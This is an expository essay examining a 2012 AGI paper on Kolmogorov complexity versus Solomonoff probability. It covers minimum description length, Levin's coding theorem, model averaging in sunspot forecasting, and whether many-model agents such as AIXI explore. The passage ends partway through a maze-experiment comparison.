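# Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov on Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff probability in general AI

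## The shortest program and the sum over all programs

*Differences between Kolmogorov Complexity and Solomonoff Probability* (2012), by Alexey Potapov, Andrew Svitenkov and Yurii Vinogradov, is about how a learning machine should treat competing explanations of its data. They presented it in Oxford at AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can learn and act in any environment instead of performing one task. Potapov was then part of AIDEUS, a Russian AGI project. By 2024 he was chief AGI officer of SingularityNET, an AI developer, according to Web Summit's *It is inevitable that AGI will be a sentient being* (2024).

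Any finite body of data fits many explanations. The sequence 0101010101 could come from a rule of strict alternation, a rule that alternates for ten digits and then prints only zeros, or coin flips that happened to fall that way. A learner can keep only the best explanation, or keep them all and weight each by its credibility. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, has a quantity for each approach. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, while Solomonoff's algorithmic probability sums contributions from every program that does.

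Potapov and colleagues conclude from the difference between Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff probability that plurality of models is "the essential feature of artificial general intelligence", and that designers should not remove it unnecessarily. They think many models predict better than one, and that an agent with many models will explore its surroundings without being separately instructed to.

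### The two quantities

Both definitions start from a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. Call it U, and write l(q) for the length in bits of a program q. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min l(q), over all programs q with U(q) = x

A million alternating digits have a tiny K, because a loop of a few instructions prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a K close to a million, because nothing much shorter than the full list will do. Algorithmic probability, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, runs over the same programs but adds where K takes a minimum:

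P(x) = Σ 2^(−l(q)), over all programs q with U(q) = x

The weight 2^(−l(q)) is the chance that a series of fair coin flips, read as bits, begins with q. So P(x) is the chance that the machine prints x when given coin flips as its program. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, uses nearly the same definition, but he counts programs whose output only has to begin with x, which suits a sequence that will continue.

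The sum makes sense only with a restriction on what counts as a program, which Potapov and colleagues leave unstated. Suppose a 20-bit program prints x and the machine ignores whatever follows it. Then two 21-bit programs also print x, as do four 22-bit programs, and so on. Each length contributes the same 2^(−20), so the total is infinite. The solution is to require self-delimiting programs, whose own bits mark where they end, so that no program is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin flips can then begin with at most one program, which makes the programs mutually exclusive events, and the sum of their probabilities cannot exceed 1. This is the Kraft inequality.

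Meeting the requirement makes programs only slightly longer. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025) describes a standard scheme that puts a row of 1s, then a 0, then the program's length in front of the program. The number of 1s gives the number of digits in the length. This adds about 20 bits to a 1,000-bit program.

No algorithm computes either quantity. To be certain that q is the shortest program for x, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those will still be running with no output. By Turing's halting theorem, no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. For K, the same result can also be proved by contradiction. If some program computed K, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would be far shorter than a billion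 bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

K and P can still be approximated. Running more programs for longer lowers the estimate of K towards its true value and raises the estimate of P, though nobody can know how close either estimate is. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) point out in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that even computing K to within a fixed error is impossible. This did not trouble Solomonoff. He compared the situation to the travelling salesman problem, where we can tell which of two routes is shorter without knowing the best one, and argued that any computable method of prediction must fail badly on some sequences. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg objects in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that any approximation someone can actually run has lost the universal reliability that recommended the ideal. His objection applies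 equally to both criteria, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

K(x) also depends on the choice of universal machine. One universal machine can imitate another using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Bauwens and colleagues quote Kolmogorov's guess that "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for the complexity of *War and Peace*, but it can matter in an argument that depends on ten bits, as one below does.

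### Minimum description length

Since nobody can search all programs, practitioners fix a manageable family of models and look for the best one in it. The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a rule for doing so, and minimum message length (MML) is a close relative. Both rest on two-part coding, which splits the description of the data into a model μ and a remainder δ that the model does not explain and that one treats as noise. Potapov and colleagues write it as

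K(x) = min [ l(μ) + K(x | μ) ], over all models μ

where K(x | μ) is the number of extra bits needed to recover x once μ is known.

A bent coin is tossed 1,000 times and lands heads 900 times. Listing the tosses one by one takes 1,000 bits. The model "heads nine times in ten" takes perhaps 10 bits, and a good code based on it can record the order of the tosses in about 469 more, because it represents the frequent outcome very briefly. The total is about 480. A model that specified every toss would leave no noise, but would itself take 1,000 bits. The model "fair coin" takes almost no bits but leaves 1,000 bits of noise. MDL selects the bent coin model, and in general it penalises both models that are too crude and models that encode the data in full.

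K is the natural foundation for this purpose, as Potapov and colleagues acknowledge. One can store or send the shortest program in place of the data, but not a sum over infinitely many programs. They add that the line between model and noise is somewhat heuristic even for K, though natural enough in each particular case.

### A case where the two disagree

Instead of relying on a single model, a mixture averages the predictions of many models, weighting each by its probability. In Solomonoff's scheme, a model's weight is its prior weight, 2 to the power of minus its length, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data observed so far. A short model that keeps mispredicting therefore contributes little to the average, as does a very long model that fits the data perfectly.

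Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a small example in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022) that separates the two criteria. Suppose the data have eliminated all but four of the programs short enough to matter. One is 4 bits long and predicts that the next digit is 0. The other three are 5 bits long and all predict 1.

The shortest program is the 4-bit one, so a learner that uses only this program expects 0. In the mixture, the 4-bit program has weight 2^(−4) = 1/16, or 2/32. The three 5-bit programs each have weight 2^(−5) = 1/32, or 3/32 together. Dividing by the total weight of 5/32 gives 0 a probability of 2/5 and 1 a probability of 3/5, so a learner that uses the mixture considers 1 more likely.

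Three 5-bit programs together weigh as much as a single program of about 3.4 bits would, if program lengths could be fractional, so they outweigh one 4-bit program. Two programs of equal length weigh as much as one program that is one bit shorter, and 256 of them weigh as much as one that is eight bits shorter. A string can therefore be probable because many programs produce it, but K doesn't reflect this because it measures only the length of the shortest program.

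### Ockham's razor and the ten-bit objection

Potapov and colleagues complain that the literature blurs the distinction between choosing one model and keeping all those that fit. Ockham's razor is usually stated as the rule that one should not assume plurality without necessity. MDL fits this rule well because it ends with one model. Writers who build on algorithmic probability also cite the razor, although their method keeps every model that fits. The paper's example is Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal agents. Some writers also treat MDL as simply the practical approximation of Solomonoff's theory, as if discarding all models but one were only a way to save computer time.

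The complaint is partly fair. It applies to deleting the longer programs, but favouring short programs while keeping the rest involves no confusion. The standard textbook by Li and Vitányi credits Epicurus with the principle of keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and uses Ockham's razor to give the shorter ones more weight. Solomonoff himself described his probabilities as being in the spirit of Ockham's razor. He called MDL and MML approximations, but said plainly that they discard the other models and that this can reduce accuracy.

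Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that brevity contributes to the reliability of Solomonoff's method at all. On his analysis, the method is reliable because its mixture gives every hypothesis in its class some positive weight, so in the long run it can never predict much worse than any of them. The same mixtures keep this property when they are rewritten in forms that have no obvious connection with program length. If he is right, the method is reliable because it uses many hypotheses, which is a better argument for Potapov's side than the complaint about slogans.

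Still, Potapov and colleagues concede that there are serious reasons to give up on algorithmic probability and use only the best model. One is that a model's weight halves with every extra bit of length. A model ten bits longer than the best one has 1/1,024 of its weight, so it contributes less than 0.1% of the total for those two models. Ten bits is barely more than one typed character. Another reason is that agents should communicate single models.

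The ten-bit calculation, however, compares the shortest program with only one other program at a time. There are 1,024 times as many strings of length n + 10 as of length n. Not all of them will be valid programs, let alone fit the data, but if about a thousand do fit and make the same predictions, their combined weight will roughly equal that of the shortest program. According to Solomonoff, MDL and algorithmic probability give about the same predictions when one model is far better than the others, but MDL is overconfident in the model it selects when many top models have similar weight. The choice of machine also matters. If complexity can differ by hundreds of bits between sensible machines, as Kolmogorov remarked, a model that is ten bits shorter than another on one machine may be longer on the next.

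So the dispute comes down to crowds. How often do large numbers of longer programs outweigh the shortest one, and by how much?

### Levin's coding theorem

On the second half of that question there is a theorem, and at first sight it is bad news for Potapov. One direction is trivial. The shortest program is itself one term of the sum, so −log₂ P(x) can never exceed K(x). Potapov and colleagues note this inequality and move on. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proved the other direction, that K(x) can exceed −log₂ P(x) by at most a constant. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, gives the result in this form:

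−log₂ P(x) = K(x), up to an additive constant

The constant depends on the universal machine, not on x, so a string with a great many long programs must also have a short one.

The proof constructs a short program for x using P(x), the total weight of all programs that print x. A tallying program runs all other programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and tracks the total weight of the programs that have printed each string so far. Whenever a string's tally passes a new power of one half, say 2^(−k), the tallying program assigns that string a codeword of roughly k bits. The Kraft inequality guarantees enough codewords because the weights of all the programs together never exceed 1. The tallying program and the codeword for x are then enough to describe x. The codeword is about −log₂ P(x) bits long, and the length of the tallying program is the constant term.

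When Soares proposed abandoning K in 2022, he met the objection that the two quantities are always so close that the choice between them hardly matters. He argued that K includes bits for decisions that make no difference. Someone who writes a program to draw a room must put the origin of the coordinates somewhere, in a corner or at the centre, and must choose which axis points up. Each choice adds bits, but any other choice would have led to an equally short program for the same picture. Taking −log₂ of the summed weights of all the programs offsets these extra bits, because the equivalent programs all contribute to the sum. Soares thought that physics supported his argument, since its laws allow many equivalent descriptions of the same events, differing in the choice of a rest frame or of a "gauge" (a convention for describing fields that has no effect on what anyone observes).

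Commenters replied that specialists knew the measure well, and that by the coding theorem it differs from K by no more than a constant. Soares accepted the theorem but denied that it settled the matter. Even if the constant is only 10 bits, he wrote, a cluster of long programs may carry up to 1,024 times the weight of the best short one. The theorem is therefore compatible with possible worlds where a single program supplies 99 percent of the probability of what we see, and with others where it supplies about a tenth of a percent.

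The argument seems logically right, and assuming a constant of only 10 bits is generous to the other side. The constant in the proof is the length of a program that simulates all programs and manages a code, and on an ordinary machine that program will be far longer than 10 bits. A constant of 100 bits permits a factor of about 10^30. In the example with four programs, the theorem guarantees only that the prediction of 1 has some program within a constant of 3.4 bits, and the 5-bit programs already satisfy that. The evidence from physics is much weaker. Soares admits that his grasp of gauge theory is tenuous, and the factor of 512 he suggests for our universe is an illustration that he did not derive.

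The commenters may also have used the wrong theorem. Levin's result is about finite strings, but Soares was measuring the complexity of functions, such as "sort this list", which bubblesort and quicksort both compute. The tallying program has to recognise when another program has produced the target. It can do this for a string by waiting until the string appears. For a function, it would have to check agreement on infinitely many inputs, which no algorithm can do in general. Lang concludes that the commenters were probably wrong, but allows that a quite different proof might support their claim. Solomonoff's own version of the probability, which counts outputs that begin with x, has a similar problem. Sterkenburg notes that it does not match the corresponding shortest-program measure even up to a constant. Even where the theorem holds, two measures that give a string close values may still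 differ in their predictions.

Lang's introduction shows that one can set up Solomonoff's theory without K. He gives each hypothesis a prior weight equal to the chance that random bits will encode it in any way, which shortens the proofs of the main results. The usual prior, based on K, can be approximated from below, and changing the machine changes it by at most a constant factor. Lang's prior changes by more than that, and he sees no way to approximate it from below. The two priors give any sequence the same overall probability up to a constant factor, but he thinks the K-based one is probably the better foundation for further theory.

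Levin's coding theorem has a more basic limitation for anyone building a working system. The short program it guarantees works by running every other program and counting the results. In practice, people can search only restricted families of models, such as neural networks of a certain size, and these generally contain no model that does this. Within such a family, the theorem sets no limit on how far the best single model can fall short of the sum over all the models in it.

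## Predicting from the best model or from a weighted average

To predict the next digit, a learner divides the probability of the data with that digit added by the probability of the data so far. By the coding theorem, the shortest program's weight is within a constant factor of Solomonoff's sum, but such factors need not cancel in the division. Suppose the shortest program always supplies at least a quarter of a string's total probability. Its weight is then too low by at most a factor of four, which is negligible for a string with probability 2^(−1000). But the ratio of two such weights can also be wrong by a factor of four, enough to change a digit's predicted probability from 20% to 80%.

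### Where the shortest program fails

Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, studied a learner that gives each string the weight 2^(−Km), where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with that string. Along nearly every sequence that a computable random source produces, this weight stays within a constant factor of Solomonoff's probability. But program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so dividing one weight by another can only give 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the true chance of a 1 is 3/8 at every step, the nearest available predictions are 1/4 and 1/2. Both are wrong by 1/8 however much data the learner sees, whereas Solomonoff's mixture converges to 3/8.

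Rescaling the predictions so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1 moves the gaps between possible predictions but doesn't remove them. The learner can then predict 1/3 or 1/2 but nothing in between, so if the true chance is 5/12, its closest predictions are still off by 1/12.

These gaps can lead to bad decisions. In one of Hutter's examples, the true chance of a 1 is 2/5, and the learner has three possible actions. The first has a loss of 0 if the next digit is 0 and a loss of 1 if it is 1. The second has a loss of 2/3 if the digit is 0 and no loss if it is 1. The third has a loss of 3/8 either way. The first two each have an average loss of 2/5, so the third is best. But it looks best only to a learner whose estimate of the chance of a 1 lies between 3/8 and 7/16, and the shortest-program learner can never have such an estimate. It keeps choosing one of the first two actions, so its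 average loss stays about 7% higher than necessary.

Hutter does not suggest that the method fails on sequences people meet in practice. When the data follow a deterministic computable rule, the learner is less than certain of the correct next digit only a limited number of times. The 3/8 example also concerns programs that print the data outright. Two-part MDL allows probabilistic models, so it can use a coin that lands on 1 with probability 3/8.

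### How quickly each method learns

Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, compared two-part MDL with a mixture over the same list of models, assuming that one model on the list generates the data. Summed over an infinite sequence of predictions, the mixture's expected squared error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model. Their bound for MDL is 1/w + ln(1/w). If the true model has a 20-bit description, its prior weight is 2^(−20), and the bound is about 14 for the mixture and about a million for MDL.

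They give an example that comes within a constant factor of this bound, so its size isn't just the result of a wasteful proof. In an everyday version of the example, 1,000 theories about a lamp have equal prior weight. The true theory is that the lamp never fails. Each of the other 999 has it failing on a different day, from day 1 to day 999. Every evening, exactly one surviving theory predicts failure the next day. MDL compares the best description in which the lamp fails with the best in which it stays lit. These are equally good, so MDL predicts a 50% chance of failure for 999 days in a row, and its total squared error is about 500. The mixture takes all the surviving theories into account, so its predicted chance of failure starts at 1 in 1,000, and its total squared error is about 1.3.

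This version of MDL selects a new best model for each possible outcome. Practitioners usually choose one model from past data and predict with that, as Potapov and colleagues do. Poland and Hutter found in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (2006) that this simpler procedure can accumulate errors on the same scale, even when every model is a coin with a fixed bias. In their example, the true coin is fair, and the alternatives are many coins with smaller and smaller biases. MDL keeps choosing one of the slightly biased coins. The error on each toss is small and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tosses, but it lasts so long that the total becomes enormous.

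Poland and Hutter also describe many situations in which MDL does about as well as the mixture. One is a family of coins in which biases with equally long descriptions are spread out instead of crowding around the true one. When models have continuously adjustable parameters, neither method's error has a finite bound, but under regular conditions (independent data and a reasonable prior, for instance) both errors grow only with the logarithm of time. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, later proved that MDL's predictions converge to the truth for any countable class of models that contains the true one, even when the data aren't independent. So with probabilistic models, the mixture's theoretical advantage is that it converges faster, and how much faster depends on how the competing models are arranged.

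All these guarantees assume that the true model is among the candidates. Potapov and colleagues' experiment does not meet this condition, because the process that produces sunspots is not a network of a few artificial neurons. We therefore cannot predict from theory how much averaging should help there.

### The sunspot experiment

Potapov and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with small dynamical neural networks. Each neuron has an activity x that changes over time at a rate set by the other neurons:

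dxᵢ/dt = f(Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xⱼ)

The numbers w are connection weights and f is a fixed activation function. Given its weights and starting activities, a network runs by itself and produces a curve for each neuron. One neuron's curve represents the sunspot series, and any other neurons act as hidden variables. Running the network past the last observation produces a forecast.

More neurons always allow a closer fit to past data, so the authors scored each network by an approximate description length:

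L = nN log₂ E + log₂ M + log₂ c + log₂ C(M², c) + ½(M + c) log₂ n

Here n is the number of observations, N is the number of quantities in each observation (one for sunspots), and E is the root-mean-square error on the training data. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the network's errors. The next two terms encode the number of neurons, M, and the number of connections, c. C(M², c) is the number of ways to choose c connections from the M² possible ones, so the fourth term specifies which connections exist. The last term encodes every weight and starting activity at ½ log₂ n bits each, which is 4 bits for 256 observations.

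The search added neurons one at a time and removed connections whenever this made L smaller. For each layout, it adjusted the weights with a combination of gradient descent, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing (a method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it proceeds). The K-model is the network with the smallest L, the only one an MDL user would keep. For the P-model, Potapov and colleagues averaged the forecasts of every network the search had generated, weighting each forecast in proportion to 2^(−L). They acknowledge that Solomonoff's method strictly averages probabilities instead of forecasts. Averaging takes almost no extra computing, because the search has to build these networks anyway.

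They trained on the Wolf numbers, a yearly index of sunspot activity, up to 1979 and tested on 1980–1988 and 1980–2001. The table gives mean squared errors for the three runs they reported. The percentages were calculated for this report from their figures.

| Run | L of K-model | −log₂ P of P-model | Error over 9 years, K → P | Error over 22 years, K → P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 798.9 | 790.6 | 900 → 795 (−11.7%) | 4,010 → 3,078 (−23.2%) |
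| 2 | 799.0 | 789.6 | 904 → 815 (−9.8%) | 3,359 → 2,926 (−12.9%) |
| 3 | 796.7 | 789.4 | 907 → 875 (−3.5%) | 3,956 → 3,705 (−6.3%) |

The weighted average has a lower error than the best model in all six comparisons. Potapov and colleagues conclude that it reduced the error by "10% to 50% depending on data", but three of the six reductions are below 10% and none is above 24%.

Switching to another activation function improves the predictions much more. The new family's P-model has a 22-year error of 529, compared with roughly 3,000 to 3,700 for the earlier ones. Merging it with the three earlier P-models lowers the error to 521, then 510, then 506. The change of function therefore cut the 22-year error by more than 80%, and merging cut what remained by about 4%. Over nine years merging did somewhat better, reducing the error from 834 to 769, which is lower than that of any of the four P-models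 alone. This favours averaging, particularly since the new family already holds about 93% of the merged weight.

A learner that keeps one model could probably have made the big improvement too. Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov report no K-model for the new function, but in the first three runs the K-model's description was 7 to 9 bits longer than the P-model's −log₂ P. If the gap was similar for the new function, the best new network had a description length L of about 792 to 794 bits. That is shorter than the description of any K-model in the table, so MDL would have chosen it.

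### What the average contains

That gap of 7 to 9 bits bears on the ten-bit objection because it means that the best network has between 0.15% and 0.6% of its P-model's weight. No other network weighs more than the best one, so the P-model must combine at least 150 networks in run 3 and more than 650 in run 2. The others are apparently the slightly longer models that together outweigh the shortest.

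However, the networks in the weighted average may be mostly near-copies of one another. Simulated annealing and gradient descent change the weights a little at a time, so they produce a series of almost identical networks. Potapov and colleagues observe that each K-model and its P-model produce curves of similar shape, and infer that the best network and its neighbours dominate the average. At about 4 bits per weight, many of those neighbours would have the same description, which a sum over descriptions should count only once. Potapov and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. If they kept them, a network's neighbourhood gained weight in the average because the search spent longer there, and −log₂ P partly reflects how the search spent its time.

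Averaging should also help somewhat whatever the weights. If the true value is 100 and two models forecast 90 and 120, their squared errors are 100 and 400, while the average forecast of 105 has a squared error of 25. If the forecasts are 110 and 130, both are too high, so their average is more accurate than one and less accurate than the other. The squared error of an average can never exceed the average squared error of its members, though it can exceed that of the best one. An equally weighted average would have been a useful comparison, because without it we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit comes from Solomonoff's weights and how much from averaging itself.

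The second dataset is an unnamed financial series, on which several P-models had similar weights but gave completely different forecasts. Over 50 steps, their errors were 0.157, 0.264 and 0.097. Merging the first two models gave an error of 0.146, and merging all three gave 0.067, about 31% below the lowest individual error. The more closely a model fitted the training data, the worse it forecast, so relying on the one that appeared best carried considerable risk. But the table only compares averages with other averages and includes no K-model, so it cannot supply the missing evidence for a 50% improvement over MDL.

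Potapov and colleagues call the financial results less reproducible. For the sunspots, they ran the search several times and show the "3 best runs" without saying how they ranked them. They give no error bars for either series. The published figures make it plausible that averaging the networks from a search improves somewhat on the best single network, but there are too few figures to show how large the improvement is in general.

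### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Larger forecasting studies also find modest gains from combining models. In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Bosch, Shchur and colleagues trained 11 forecasting models on each of 50 datasets and compared eight ways of using them. Weighting the models by their performance on held-back data gave an average error about 4% lower than choosing the single best performer. Still, choosing one model was the best method on nine datasets, while weighting by performance was best on three. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) reports a larger advantage on five databases of intensive-care measurements, where combining models separately for each variable beat the best single model by 6.1% to 11.0%.

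The performance weights that Bosch and colleagues tested penalize error much less than Solomonoff's do. One of their schemes divides 1 by a model's error, so a model with twice the error gets half the weight. With weights of 2^(−L), the penalty for a worse fit grows with the number of observations. Given 1,000 observations, a network whose error is 1% larger needs about 14 extra bits and gets roughly 1/21,000 of the weight. On long series, a P-model will therefore usually turn into a K-model unless several networks are almost exactly tied. The recent successes of averaging support keeping many models, but they do not show that 2^(−L) is the right way to weight them.

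For language models, the result depends on what else one could do with the same resources. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (word fragments) of text. They estimate that enlarging one model without limit would lower prediction loss to 3.43, while averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would lower it to 3.34. Averaging just three of these models gets below 3.43. They also trained a single small model to imitate an average of eight and kept 83% of the gain, so a system may need many models while learning but only one afterwards.

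When computing power is the limit instead of data, a single larger model usually still predicts better than an average of smaller ones. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, gave averages and single models the same computing budget and found that most averages predicted worse, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Their results also suggest why averaging near-copies helps less. The gain from averaging comes from disagreement between the models, and according to the formula they fitted, models that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between independently trained ones. Networks from a single search for sunspot models may well gain less from averaging for the same reason.

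Potapov and colleagues believe that the benefit of averaging explains why "mixtures of experts" proved so useful in machine learning. A mixture of experts usually means a system in which a router sends each input to a few specialised networks and combines their outputs. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that the weights depend on the input, and that using only a few experts at a time lets a model grow while limiting the computation each prediction needs. In Solomonoff's mixture, by contrast, every model is a competing explanation of all the data. Potapov and colleagues' explanation fits committees of separately trained models much better, and they may have had these in mind too, since they write loosely of "different compositions and mixtures of experts".

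## Whether many models make an agent explore

An agent's actions, unlike a forecaster's predictions, determine what data it gets next, so an agent with a wrong model may never make the observations that would correct it. Potapov and colleagues argue that an agent that averages over many models avoids this problem because it will sometimes act in order to learn, without any special instruction to do so. They call this inductive behaviour, though most of the literature calls it exploration.

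### The case against a single model

The standard theoretical example of an agent that averages is AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that takes an action in each cycle, receives an observation and a reward, and tries to make its total reward as large as possible. If the agent knew how likely each response of its environment was, ordinary decision theory would give it the best plan. AIXI doesn't know, so it uses Solomonoff's mixture instead. Roughly, it follows the policy p with the highest value of

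Σ 2^(−l(q)) V(p, q), over all programs q that fit the history so far

Each q is a program that simulates a possible environment, and V(p, q) is the reward from following policy p in that environment from now on. A policy specifies a response to everything that might happen, so "try the new lever, and go back to the old one if the new one gives less reward" is a single policy. AIXI is uncomputable, like the mixture it relies on.

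Potapov and colleagues compare the two kinds of agent in a simple Markov environment, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees the state directly but has to estimate these chances from experience. They support their case with reasoning and give no figures for this comparison.

Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov assume that all the candidate models are equally complex. The best model then matches the observed frequencies, so after a single trial it gives the observed result a probability of 1. An agent that trusts this model repeats whichever action gave the highest reward on its first trial. It may drop an action that later gives lower rewards, but it won't return to one that started badly unless every other action looks worse. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten, and another always gives 0.2. If the better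 lever gives nothing on its first pull, the agent concludes that it never will and pulls the other one forever.

After one failure, an agent that averages over all possible payout rates, with equal prior weights, still gives the better lever a 1/3 chance of paying. That is more than 0.2, so the agent tries that lever again. In general, many models have similar weights while data are scarce, so the agent expects similar rewards from different actions. Its preferences keep changing until it has tried nearly all of them.

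Potapov and colleagues add a second reason for the agent to explore, which concerns planning. The agent can repeat an unfamiliar action many times if it turns out well, and drop it after one try if it turns out badly. Trying it is therefore worthwhile on average, unless some familiar action already gives reliably high rewards.

Assuming that all models are equally complex makes the MDL agent in the comparison weaker than a real one. If every model has the same length, choosing the shortest description means choosing the model that fits the data best, which is maximum likelihood. After a single pull, a real MDL agent could prefer a simple model that treats the lever as a fair coin to one that treats it as worthless.

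### What averaging and planning each contribute

To illustrate the planning argument, suppose an agent has ten steps left. A familiar action gives a reward of r per step, and an unfamiliar one is equally likely to give 1 on every step or 0 on every step. If the agent tries the unfamiliar action and it gives 1, the agent keeps using it and collects 10. If it gives 0, the agent switches to the familiar action and collects 9r. Trying the unfamiliar action yields 5 + 4.5r on average, while staying with the familiar one yields 10r, so the agent should explore whenever r is below about 0.91.

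With n steps left, the threshold is n/(n + 1). It is about 0.99 with 100 steps left and 0.5 on the last step, when the agent can no longer use what it learns.

An agent that averages over the same two models but doesn't foresee learning anything expects 0.5 per step from the unfamiliar action. It compares 5 with 10r and tries the action only if r is below 0.5. Averaging alone gets the threshold to 0.5, and planning raises it the rest of the way. Planning can't raise the threshold for an agent that is certain of one deterministic model, because that agent expects to learn nothing, however far ahead it looks.

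A single model can also contain the uncertainty. Suppose an agent has one model, in which a hidden coin toss decided before the agent arrived whether the unfamiliar action gives a reward. An agent that plans with this model will use the same threshold of n/(n + 1), because the calculation depends on uncertainty about the action's results, whether that uncertainty is between models or inside one.

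Optimism is another way to make an agent with one model explore. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes an agent for Markov environments that starts with a single, overly optimistic model. When the agent acts on this model, it either discovers something that corrects the model or is already behaving almost as well as possible. The method finds a near-optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is a direct counterexample, in the same kind of environment, to the idea that only an agent with many models will explore.

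In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) extend the approach beyond Markov environments. Their agent has a finite list of possible environments. It picks the one in which it could get the most reward, acts as if that environment were the real one until an observation contradicts it, and then picks again from those that remain. If no observation ever contradicts the chosen environment, the agent gets the reward it expected, which is at least as much as it could get in the real environment.

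They also limit the number of mistakes in deterministic environments. If there are ten candidates and each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, there are at most 230 steps on which the agent falls short of the best attainable value by more than a tenth of the maximum.

However, optimism can lower an agent's reward. In the ten-step example, an optimistic agent tries the unfamiliar action whenever r is below 1, even on the last step. If r is 0.9, it gives up 0.9 for an average of 0.5. The designer also has to build in the optimism, so Potapov and colleagues can still say that their agent explores without being told to. But their stronger claim, that exploration arises only from considering many models, is wrong.

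### When AIXI explores too little

AIXI may stop exploring too soon, even though its mixture includes every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in any computable environment. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, two years before Potapov and colleagues presented their paper.

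Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action never gives a reward and 1/4 that it gives one from the beginning, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step.

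On the first step, trying the second action is worth 0.5875 and the safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that this action will ever give a reward is only 1/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. The agent then returns to the safe action permanently, so it won't discover if the second action starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

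Given its prior weights, the agent correctly weighs what it would lose by trying again against a small chance of success. But once it stops exploring, nothing will correct those weights.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how severe this can be. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct an environment that acts normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment a very large prior weight. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the result is still a legitimate Solomonoff mixture.

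If the threatening environment has 99% of the weight, deviating from the prescribed behaviour has an expected value below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will conform as long as the expected value of conforming is above 0.01. It then never tests the threat, so the threatening environment keeps its 99% weight.

The rigged machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one in this case. Changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors when predicting a deterministic sequence, but it can stop an agent from taking any exploratory action.

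Such a prior is obviously contrived. Leike and Hutter also note that averaging over all Markov environments in which an agent can get from any state to any other does lead to optimal behaviour, provided the agent looks further ahead as time passes. The conclusion of Potapov and colleagues can therefore hold in the simple setting they chose, but it does not carry over to agents in general.

One remedy is to act on a single model drawn at random. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that picks each environment with a probability equal to that environment's current weight. The agent follows the best policy for the chosen environment long enough to cover most of the reward it cares about, then picks again. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every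 environment on its list.

The weight of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps returning to it and learns how well the right policy works. The agent keeps many models, as Potapov and colleagues recommend, but never averages over them when it plans.

Thorough exploration is not always desirable either. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep testing even very unlikely ideas. Cohen and colleagues prove that if no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never risked finding out, and they consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable for the same reason.

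*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI implicitly settles the trade-off between exploring and collecting rewards, exploring only where it expects the knowledge to be useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) warns that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever becoming optimal, and recommends adding exploration such as the random draws just described.

### A test in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared several of these agents in small simulated mazes. A dispenser somewhere in a 10-by-10 grid gave 100 points each time it dispensed a reward. Agents lost 1 point for each step over an empty tile and 10 for each collision with a wall. They were given the layout but not the dispenser's location. One agent averaged over all possible locations with equal weights. The MDL agent assumed the dispenser was at the first location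 on its list that it had not yet ruled out.

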